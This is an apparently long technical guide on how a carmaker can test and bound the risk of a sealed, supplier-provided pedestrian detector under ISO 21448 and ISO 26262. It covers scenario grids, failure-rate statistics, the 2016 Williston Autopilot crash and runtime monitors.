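The supplier of an undisclosed component may know about hazardous scenarios that the carmaker doesn't. For example, it may have a file of several hundred scenes that its detector fails on. Those scenes are in area 2 (known hazardous) for the supplier but in area 3 (unknown hazardous) for the carmaker, which could spend months rediscovering them if the evidence package leaves them out.

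### A grid of conditions

The tester starts from the operating domain, lists conditions that might confuse the detector, and derives concrete scenes from them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the same order of work. A first grid for the pedestrian detector might have five factors:

- Light: daylight, low sun, dusk, or night with street lamps
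- Rain: none, light or heavy
- Clothing: light, dark or reflective
- Occlusion (what something else hides): nothing, the legs or one side of the body
- Posture: walking, crouching, sitting in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations, too many to stage on a track. The carmaker can choose 16 of them so that every pair of values, such as dusk and a wheelchair, occurs at least once. But light, rain and clothing alone have 36 combinations, and 16 scenes can include at most 16 of those.

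*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) says that an unknown hazardous scenario can come from an unknown combination of known factors or from a factor nobody has considered. A grid of known factors can uncover only the combinations, and the people who choose the factors have blind spots. Safety engineer Kaushik Madala says in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles* that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway. About 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways.

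The carmaker has three sources of scenes, each with a different weakness. Recordings from its own cars are realistic, but they will contain few people crouching in heavy rain, and somebody has to label them. On a test track, engineers can put a dummy under a sprinkler at dusk, but they can stage only a few scenes a day. They also need to drive at realistic speeds because, as Madala notes, camera images may blur at 100 km/h.

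A simulator can produce thousands of scenes overnight. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to generate layouts for a simulator, which runs them and flags any in which the navigation software crosses a safety boundary. The method describes scenes by the position of objects, such as in a narrow passage or among clutter, so it should be better at finding cases where the detector misses a pedestrian behind a van than cases where it misses one in glare. The detector may also react to the artificial look of simulated images. The carmaker can check this by rebuilding fifty of its track scenes in the simulator. If the detector's answers often differ between the two versions, the carmaker can use the simulated results to choose which scenes to stage next, but they shouldn't count as evidence.

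Recorded and simulated images are useful only if the tester can feed them into the encrypted program in place of live camera images, so the contract should allow this.

### Changing one factor at a time

In the invented results below, each row covers 200 staged scenes at 70 km/h. The baseline is an adult in a light coat walking across a dry road in daylight. The braking software needs the detector to report the person in five consecutive images, so a scene counts as a success only if that happens early enough for the car to stop.

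| Change from the baseline | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 199 |
| Dusk | 196 |
| Heavy rain | 194 |
| Dark coat | 198 |
| Dusk and heavy rain | 190 |
| Dusk and dark coat | 193 |
| Heavy rain and dark coat | 192 |
| Dusk, heavy rain and dark coat | 92 |
| Legs hidden | 167 |
| Crouching | 163 |

Dusk alone reduces successes by three, heavy rain by five and a dark coat by one. If the effects added up, all three together would leave 190 successes, but the table shows 92. The results for pairs of conditions give almost no sign of this drop, so a tester who stopped at pairs would have missed the worst condition in the table.

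The tester can now hold the rain and the coat constant and vary only the light. Suppose the detector works at 410 lux and fails at 10 lux. The tester can try the midpoint, keep the half of the range where the change must lie, and repeat. Six steps locate the limit to within about 6 lux. With 20 scenes per step, this takes 120 scenes, whereas testing 64 evenly spaced light levels would take 1,280. The method is reliable only if detection never improves as the light fades. It may improve around the time the street lamps come on, so the tester should also try a few darker levels.

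Each of the 20 scenes has to differ slightly, for example in the person's position or the pattern of the rain, because repeating the same image adds no information. As Madala explains, developers can make a network deterministic, and if it then gets an image wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The tester also has to rule out a camera fault before recording a performance limitation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns sensor hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental effects to ISO 21448. Some cases involve both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. A tester who sees only that the detector does badly in the rain could mistake the effect of the cracked lens for a limitation of the network.

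A limit that holds in one situation may be wrong in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise driving models, which plan a path from camera images, could tolerate in each of six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. The study also found that two disturbances can cause the same average path error but differ in how often the error is severe. Banning use of the pedestrian brake in all heavy rain would give up its protection in daylight, when the detector succeeds in 192 to 194 of 200 scenes.

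The carmaker turns a row of the table into a risk by multiplying the miss rate by how often the condition occurs. Suppose a person steps out in front of a given car once every 20,000 km under baseline conditions, and once every 500,000 km at dusk in heavy rain wearing a dark coat. The detector misses 1 in 200 people under baseline conditions, which is one miss every 4 million km. It misses 108 in 200 under the rarer condition, which is one miss about every 930,000 km. The rarer condition causes more than four times as many misses as the baseline.

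Combined frequencies are easy to get wrong when the conditions are related. If dusk makes up 5% of driving, heavy rain 4%, and 40% of people wear dark coats, multiplying the three gives 1 in 1,250. But people wear dark coats mostly in the colder, wetter months, and if 80% wear them on rainy evenings, the true share is at least twice as high. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such dependence when they argue from exposure.

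### Searching with a limited number of queries

A grid covers only the listed conditions, at the chosen steps, but an automated search can also test conditions between those steps. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and found five techniques: taking scenarios from recorded data, combining building blocks systematically, drawing on expert knowledge, choosing at random, and optimising. In optimisation, the tester defines a score for how bad a scene is, and a program repeatedly changes the scene to make it worse by that score.

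The number of queries this takes depends heavily on what the detector outputs. If the detector fails in one in 10,000 of the scenes a simulator can produce, a random search would need 10,000 queries on average to find a failure, and a correct detection gives no information about where to look next. The detector's confidence score can guide the search. If the score for a pedestrian falls from 0.95 to 0.80 when the simulator lowers the sun, and to 0.60 when it adds a wet road, the program can keep changing the scene in that direction. The score doesn't help if it stays at 0.95 until the detector misses the pedestrian entirely. Madala warns that a network's output probability can be high when its answer deserves little confidence.

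Many detectors report only people who score above some threshold, so a search for missed people loses the scores that guide it just before it reaches a miss. The carmaker should ask for a test version that also lists low-scoring candidates. This reveals nothing about the weights and takes the supplier almost no effort to deliver, but somebody has to confirm that the test version otherwise behaves exactly like the one in the car.

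A search also produces a biased sample, because it targets scenes where the detector is likely to fail. If a program finds 40 failures in 2,000 queries, the carmaker can't conclude that the detector fails 2% of the time on the road. The 40 scenes show where the detector is weak, but the carmaker still has to find out how often drivers meet such conditions.

### What secrecy hides from the tester

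The first problem with not seeing the training data is wasted effort. Suppose the supplier has fewer than 50 training images for 30 of the 432 combinations in the grid. Testing every combination with 20 scenes would take 8,640 scenes, but a tester who knew which 30 were rare could start with 600. The supplier could provide a ranked list of its rarest conditions without showing any images.

The carmaker also cannot tell whether its test scenes were training scenes. A network can do well on an image it has trained on without being able to handle similar ones. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in a public collection of street images and 95% in the carmaker's new recordings. The supplier may have trained on the public collection, or the new recordings may simply be harder. To distinguish these explanations, the carmaker can return to some of the streets in the public collection and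 take new pictures in similar light and traffic. If the detector does clearly worse on these pictures too, the 99% is probably worthless as evidence.

Avoiding the problem is easier than diagnosing it. The carmaker should record its test images after the supplier has frozen the version, and run the tests on its own computers. It should also hold back a second set of images, because once the carmaker reports a failure, the supplier will reasonably train the next version on that scene, which can then no longer show whether the weakness has gone.

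Finally, the tester cannot see whether two failures share a cause. In the table, the detector does badly with crouching people and with people whose legs are hidden. Both groups might look too short. The detector's limit is 40 pixels, which is how tall a 0.9-metre figure appears at 27 metres with the lens the supplier assumed. The car needs those 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h. At 50 km/h, it can detect the figure as late as about 14 metres and still stop, and at that distance the figure appears nearly twice as tall. If the detector finds both groups at the lower speed, height probably explains both failures. If it still misses crouching people, posture is a separate problem. Slower driving also reduces blur, so a careful tester would repeat the comparison at 70 km/h with larger dummies. The supplier might be able to answer the question in an afternoon using the training records.

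### The crossing lorry in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relied partly on vision technology from Mobileye. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, records that the lorry was turning left across the car's side of the highway. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h), and neither its collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

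Tests across a grid of light and weather conditions would not have predicted this crash, because the afternoon was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high behind the car. The unusual factor was the lorry's direction of travel. Mobileye's spokesman, Dan Galves, said in a statement published by Electrek that the industry defined automatic emergency braking as a means of avoiding rear-end collisions. Systems of that generation would not brake for a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018, so the supplier knew about the limit.

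Tesla gave a different explanation. Its officials said that Autopilot had difficulty telling the trailer's white side from an overhead sign, according to eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash*. In the terms of ISO 21448, published later, Tesla described a performance limitation, whereas Mobileye described a scenario that the specification left out. More pictures of white trailers would help with Tesla's problem but would not make a brake respond to crossing traffic that its designers had excluded. A track test with a dark trailer crossing the car's path could have separated the two explanations. If the car still didn't brake, the white paint could not be the only cause. The NTSB's finding is closer to Mobileye's account. The trade magazine ISHN reported that the board found that recognising the crossing lorry was outside both the system's design and its abilities.

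Whether such a limit is dangerous depends on where people use the product. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps, so nobody turns left across them. The road near Williston was a divided highway with ordinary junctions, but Tesla's software classified it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

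The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which resulted from his relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Its probable cause did not name Mobileye's limit.

A sentence in the manual was not enough, so the product has to enforce a supplier's known limit as a restriction, or something else in the car has to cover the hazard. The carmaker should also have a statement of the limit, with the uncovered crash situations listed, before it decides on which roads drivers may use the function. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, made a more general statement in September 2016, four months after the crash, when he said publicly that Autopilot was "not designed to cover all possible crash situations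 in a safe manner" (Fortune, 2016).

### Estimating what nobody has found

A sceptical assessor could still object that all this testing proves little, because nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The carmaker may have found 60 kinds of miss, but it cannot say how much of area 3 is left without knowing whether the total is 65 or 6,000. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the set of hazardous scenarios. They concluded that the scenarios from existing generation techniques did not meet the standard's requirements, and that no test suite can cover the whole real world.

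The objection is right about the count. However, the carmaker mainly needs to know how often a new kind of failure will turn up, and it can estimate that from the failures it has already seen. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has overlooked:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures

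Suppose test cars drive 10 million km and miss a person 400 times, and engineers sort these misses into 60 kinds. If 20 of those kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next miss is of a new kind is about 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. The cars miss someone every 25,000 km on average, so a new kind appears about every 500,000 km. Even if the supplier fixed all 60 known kinds, the cars would still miss someone about that often. The carmaker can compare this rate with its acceptance criterion without knowing how many kinds remain undiscovered.

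A related formula from ecology gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. With 20 kinds seen once and 10 seen twice, the result is 400 ÷ 20 = 20 unseen kinds. There is no corresponding maximum, so the assessor's 6,000 remains possible, but most of those kinds would have to be extremely rare.

These estimates answer the objection only under certain conditions. The misses have to come from ordinary driving, because misses found by a search program would distort the counts. The engineers also have to group the misses sensibly, which is hard without the internals because they can go only by appearance. If they file "dark coat" and "dark umbrella" separately when both have the same cause, they create more kinds of miss seen only once and make the detector look less well understood than it is.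 A retrained detector needs a new count. Most importantly, the estimates leave out any miss that nobody notices.

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. Even 10 million km of road testing is far less than customers will drive. ISO 21448 therefore requires the carmaker to define a monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention emergency reactions by the system and unexpected driver interventions as events worth recording. The car can also save the preceding images when the pedestrian brake's detector first reports a person at 8 metres on an open road, because it probably missed the same person at 30 metres. This catches many misses that end harmlessly, but not people whom the detector never finds.

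Fleet logs can also show where the carmaker has little experience. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling each stretch of a log with one of 21 driving behaviours and the conditions at the time, then calculating which combinations the fleet has covered. A carmaker could do something similar with its own grid. If customers often drive at dusk in heavy rain but the test campaign included only a few such hours, the carmaker knows to test those conditions next.

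Ullrich and colleagues describe a more direct check, which compares images from customers' cars with the training data to show when the roads no longer resemble what the detector learned from. Only the supplier can make that comparison, but the contract could require it to do so every month on a sample of the carmaker's images, with faces and number plates blurred, and to report which conditions have become more common than they were in training.

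## Work out how much testing can prove

Suppose the supplier retrains the pedestrian detector on the scenes it failed, and the new version finds the person in all 200 fresh scenes of someone in a dark coat at dusk in heavy rain, up from 92 for the old version. This is a clear improvement, but a detector that misses one such person in 100 would still get through 200 scenes without a miss about 13% of the time. The number of tests the carmaker needs depends on the miss rate it wants to rule out, and it can calculate that number before booking the test track.

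### The 3/p rule

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the person in one encounter, and n the number of test encounters. If the encounters are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The smallest such value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

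The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. This leaves

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The carmaker needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The mix of encounters must match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

If the plan allows one miss, the tester uses the chance of at most one miss, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 4.74 ÷ p.

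| Miss rate to exclude | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The carmaker has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,000 after seeing one miss, the detector gets two chances to pass. A detector exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%.

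The supplier and the carmaker have opposite interests in this choice. A detector with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of missing at least once in 30,000 encounters, and so of failing a test that allows no misses. If the test runs for 47,000 encounters and allows one miss, the detector's chance of failing drops to 8%. The supplier may therefore prefer the longer test and could offer to pay for it.

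False braking can happen at any moment, so the tester counts hours instead of encounters, and the same rule applies. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes about 30 million hours without a false braking. One car driving nonstop would need about 3,400 years, and 1,000 cars would need nearly three and a half. The acceptance criterion of one false braking in 240,000 km is far easier to show, because it takes 720,000 km without an incident, which ten test cars can drive in a year.

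The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector exactly at the limit would pass one campaign in 20, so a supplier whose products are all slightly too weak will occasionally have one pass.

### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

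They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive new inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They doubted that real-time control systems could benefit from this exception. The pedestrian brake partly can, because people seldom step out in front of a given car and a computer can replay recorded encounters quickly. This makes the miss rate easier to test than the rate of false braking, though someone still has to collect the recordings.

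Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t hours without failure, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

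Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap between the reliability that testing can demonstrate and the reliability required. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes more testing and improves the program less. In data from some large programs, about a third of the faults each showed up roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

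There is a reason to set requirements as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even if nobody can check them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Regulators responded in different ways. The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good development practice. A draft British nuclear guide from 1991 did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which is about the lowest that 30,000 tests can show.

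The same arithmetic later became well known through self-driving cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) used the American rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night. *Driving to Safety*, the underlying report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that testing would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence. The fleet of 100 cars is out of date, but the required mileage follows from the death rate and hasn't changed much.

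Testing is still useful at moderate failure rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards therefore tend to leave such numbers out, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Quantifying reliability is worthwhile for the carmaker's limit of 10⁻⁴ per encounter.

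### Using what the assessor already believes

The 3/p rule ignores what the carmaker knew before the first test, but Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor starts with a prior, a curve showing how likely each possible miss rate is before testing, and updates it with the results. However, nobody can justify the whole curve for a neural network, and its shape matters most at low miss rates, where there are few data.

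Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. The assessor might state only an 80% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁵. The calculation then assumes the least favourable curve that fits this statement. If the limit is 10⁻⁴, the worst case puts the 80% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 20% just above 10⁻⁴, where a detector breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

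c(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where c is the prior confidence, a is the better rate (10⁻⁵) and p is the limit (10⁻⁴). Solving for a final confidence of 95% gives:

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁵ or better | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 30% | 42,100 |

The last two rows exceed 30,000 because they give a stronger result, the probability that this particular detector meets the limit. The 3/p rule shows only how often a bad detector would pass.

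The table also shows how much extra testing is needed when a supplier withholds its records. An assessor who has read the supplier's data requirements, label checks and development log might defend a prior of 80%, but one who has seen only an encrypted program and a data sheet would struggle to defend 50%. Starting from 50% instead of 80% requires 15,400 more clean encounters, and the carmaker can show the supplier that figure when asking for the records.

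A supplier's good reputation justifies only limited prior confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and an observer has no other prior knowledge, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This gives 80% after three successes and 90% after eight. Success here would mean a detector with a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁵, and showing that by testing takes 300,000 encounters without a miss for each earlier product.

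The new product also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between programs. For a trained detector, it would be natural to compare the training data and the training procedure, but the supplier withholds both. The carmaker therefore can't tell whether the fourth detector came from the same process as the first three or from a new team with cheaper labels.

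Even a well-founded prior has limits. Littlewood and Strigini showed that engineers who will test for only a thousand hours, but want to expect a million hours without failure, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing. In the table, a prior confidence of 95% would need no tests at all, and an assessor should be suspicious of any safety case that starts near that figure.

### When the assumptions fail

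The 3/p rule requires independent tests, and consecutive video images are far from independent. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one image, it will usually find the same pedestrian in the next, so the second success adds almost no evidence. At 30 images a second, 30,000 images cover less than 17 minutes of driving.

An aviation example shows how much this can matter. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that finds runways in camera images. They set aside 3,488 real images for the final test, and these came from only nine flights. Survey statisticians have a formula for such clustered data:

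equivalent independent images = total images ÷ [1 + (images per flight − 1) × correlation]

The correlation ranges from 0, if results from the same flight are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With about 388 images per flight, a correlation of 0.1 makes the 3,488 images equivalent to 88 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them equivalent to 18. Eighty-eight clean results rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The carmaker should count each encounter once, however many images it contains, and be wary of encounters that share a street, a dummy or an afternoon, because their results may also be correlated.

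Test scenes also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use. A detector might be perfect except on wet roads at night with oncoming headlights, where it misses one person in five. If this situation makes up one encounter in 1,000, the true miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit. A campaign of 30,000 encounters in the right proportions includes 30 of these and would record no misses only about once in 800 attempts. If the test team avoids wet nights and includes only three, the campaign records no misses about half the time. The tester may test rare conditions more often, but then has to weight each result by how common the condition is on the road.

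A test campaign without failures, like a record of prior use, is evidence only for similar environments. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

Someone or something has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than running the program. If this judge catches only two thirds of the misses, 30,000 apparently clean encounters exclude only miss rates above 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the carmaker needs 45,000 to make up for it. But if the carmaker labels its recordings with another neural network, and both networks fail to detect people in wheelchairs at night, no number of tests will reveal the problem. A lidar on the test car, or people who check a random sample of the recordings, would make a better judge because they are less likely to miss the same pedestrians.

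### Updates

Any change to the model restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that earlier results don't simply carry over even to a repaired program, because a bad repair can make it worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure. If a supplier sends a new version every three months, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for each one would take about 14,000 cars driving day and night.

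Recordings reduce the work considerably. Werling and colleagues store the sensor data and the true positions of objects from their track tests, and run each new software version on the stored data. The carmaker could do the same. Thirty thousand encounters of ten seconds each come to 83 hours of video, which ten computers can replay overnight. The count of encounters still restarts with each new version, but the carmaker can reuse the recordings unless that version needs a different camera.

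When a supplier submits several versions for testing on the same recordings, one may pass by chance. If it submits ten versions, each exactly at the limit and each with different weaknesses, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to validation data so that the data cannot influence development, even indirectly. The carmaker should also limit how many versions the supplier may submit against the same recordings, and add new encounters for the version it intends to use.

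Instead of starting a new count, the carmaker could try to show that the new version behaves like the old one by comparing their outputs. To show that the two versions disagree in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, it needs 30,000 encounters without a disagreement. Testing the new version directly would take the same number, though the comparison doesn't require anyone to label the images. To use fewer encounters, the carmaker needs to know what changed. If the supplier altered only the program that passes the list to the braking software, and an assessor confirms that the weights are identical, most of the earlier evidence still applies. If the supplier retrained the network, the argument that the two versions behave alike is weak even with full disclosure.

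### BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a finished vehicle safe by field testing alone. Their March 2025 framework avoids this by measuring parts of the system and calculating how the parts' errors combine. Moritz Werling works at BMW, Rainer Faller at exida, Wolfgang Betz at the engineering firm Eracons and Daniel Straub at the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely the developers' own account of their method.

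They estimate a component's failure probability from tests as

(failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

This formula comes from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. It gives an average, which is lower than the 95% limit. After 1,000 clean encounters, the formula gives about one in 1,000, while the 3/p rule excludes only rates above three in 1,000. A carmaker comparing reports from two suppliers has to check which figure each report gives.

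In one paper's introductory example, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the person. If the sensors fail independently, the system's estimated failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who treated the system as a single sealed box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many. The 1,000 encounters cannot confirm that the sensors fail independently, because even if they do, two or more would miss the same pedestrian only about once in 90,000 encounters.

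For a realistic hazard, the method adds a model of the traffic. If the hazard is a vehicle stopped half in the lane, the engineers take the distribution of speeds, angles and positions from customers' cars. They draw 1,000 random cases from it, stage them on a test track, and measure the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle. They then simulate 100,000 encounters, combining these distances with braking errors and crash data.

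With invented figures, the result was about one severe or fatal injury per million hours, roughly seven times the rate for human drivers in the same example. The simulation also showed that most of the risk came from the car's own speed, so the engineers limited how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. A pass-or-fail test of the whole car would have needed far more driving to reach the same conclusion.

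A carmaker that buys a detector without access to its internals can copy much of this, since it can still measure detection distances. The weak point is the list of factors to vary. BMW's engineers compile theirs from expert knowledge and the software design, but the buyer has only expert knowledge. If it leaves out a factor that matters, the simulation will give a precise result for the wrong conditions.

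The framework supported a system that works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMWBlog reports that BMW is dropping the system from the revised 7 Series, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the decision to the system's high cost and few uses. Neither reason casts doubt on the statistics, but the withdrawal will limit the road experience available to check them.

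### A verifier for aviation

Durand and colleagues, from the autonomous-flight company Xwing and Stanford University, proposed a method in 2023 that works with any type of model. They chose not to examine the network's internals. Their verifier describes the operating domain by a few quantities, such as the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. It tests the detector at selected points and fits a simple statistical model to the successes and failures. It then uses that model to choose the next points, mostly near the boundary where the detector begins to fail. Finally, it weights the failure region by how often aircraft fly there.

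The runway detector was allowed to fail in one approach in 10,000. The demonstration was deliberately stopped after 33 iterations, when the estimated failure probability was 58 in 10,000, to show what an applicant could do about a poor result. One remedy was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it met the target.

The verifier needs fewer tests because it relies on the assumption that failures form connected regions, so that success at 1.0 and at 1.2 miles implies success in between. Without this assumption, 33 independent tests with no failures would exclude only failure rates above about 9%. The assumption is plausible for distance, since a runway shrinks gradually in the image, but less plausible for clothing, where a detector may miss one pattern of reflective jacket and find all the others. The carmaker could use such a verifier for light and distance,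 and sample clothing and posture at random.

Even this approach requires some disclosure. Durand and colleagues require a traceable record of the network's architecture, settings and weights, so that an assessor can confirm which model was tested. They regard records of the training data as good practice but less critical for certification.

### TÜV SÜD and QuantPi

The partnership between TÜV SÜD and QuantPi, which tests models without seeing their parameters or training data, could make this kind of evidence a regular part of certification. The tests run on the customer's computers, so the supplier doesn't have to send the model anywhere.

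It is less clear how far the recognition goes. QuantPi's chief executive, Philipp Adamidis, speaks of "formal recognition" of its evidence by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. Benedikt Pulver, who heads machine safety at TÜV SÜD, praises the quality of QuantPi's results and describes a path towards certification. QuantPi's quality system is "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which is a weaker claim than accreditation. The announcement names no certified product and gives no failure rate or number of tests. For now, a supplier can assume that TÜV SÜD is prepared to consider a QuantPi report, mainly for robots and other machines.

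For the pedestrian detector, such a report could support a claim that one identified version misses fewer than one person in 10,000 under a stated profile. It could also compare groups of pedestrians, though each group needs its own tests. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each of 12 groups takes 3,000 encounters per group without a miss, or 36,000 in all.

The report could not support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because a platform's confidence limits are calculated in the same way as any others. It also could not show that the supplier's training data were adequate, or why the detector missed the people it did. The carmaker should therefore ask for four things that a supplier can disclose without revealing any of the model's weights: the number of independent encounters behind each figure, where the scenes came from, who or what judged the answers, and the digital fingerprint of the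 version tested.

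## Limit the harm with monitors and redundant components

The carmaker would need about 30 million hours of testing without an incident to show that the car brakes without cause at most once in ten million hours. It can avoid most of that testing by changing the car so that a wrong entry from the pedestrian detector no longer leads directly to hard braking. The changes are to the carmaker's own software and sensors, so most don't depend on what the supplier discloses.

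### Finding a safe state

A monitor is a separate, usually simpler, element that checks a component's output and overrides it when it looks unsafe. It needs a safe state, in which the system can ignore the component without doing harm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early examples, both of which compare the outputs of two programs without having to work out which is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree.

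The pedestrian brake has no safe default like a red signal. Keeping the brakes off is harmless on an empty road but may be fatal if somebody is there. Because the driver remains responsible, the carmaker can argue that turning off automatic braking and giving a warning is a safe state, since the car is then much like one without the function. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the standard similarly makes the tacit assumption that a vehicle is safe once it has switched off a faulty function. This assumption fails for a car with no driver ready to take over, because the car needs another way to keep driving.

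The simplest override is a limit on the output, such as BMW's limit on steering force. Engineers can build the limit to ASIL D with conventional methods. With it in place, Werling and colleagues allow the lane-keeping system to fail as often as once in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can easily check. The carmaker could similarly let the detector alone trigger braking of up to 3 metres per second squared, and require confirmation from another sensor for anything harder. But if a car at 50 km/h starts braking 20 metres before a pedestrian, it hits them at about 31 km/h with this limit, when it could have stopped well short without it.

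A limit or monitor is useless if a fault in the detector can spread to it. On a shared processor, the sealed program could overwrite the braking software's memory or use up all the computing time. Part 9 of ISO 26262 requires the detector to meet the highest ASIL of the software it shares the processor with, unless the carmaker shows that the detector cannot interfere with that software. A separate processor or memory protection usually solves the problem. The carmaker can test the separation without the internals by replacing the sealed program with one designed to cause such faults.

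### What a simple monitor can check

ISO 26262 lists several mechanisms for detecting software errors, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. In general they work as well for learned components as for programmed ones, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* notes. For the output failures in the carmaker's hazard analysis, they might look like this:

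| Output failure | Possible check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen list | The image number has to increase | A few lines of ordinary code |
| Late | Reject any list more than 100 milliseconds old | A reliable clock |
| Misplaced | A person cannot jump half a metre between images | Correction for the car's own motion |
| Flickering | Keep a person on the list for a few images after they vanish | A simple tracking program |
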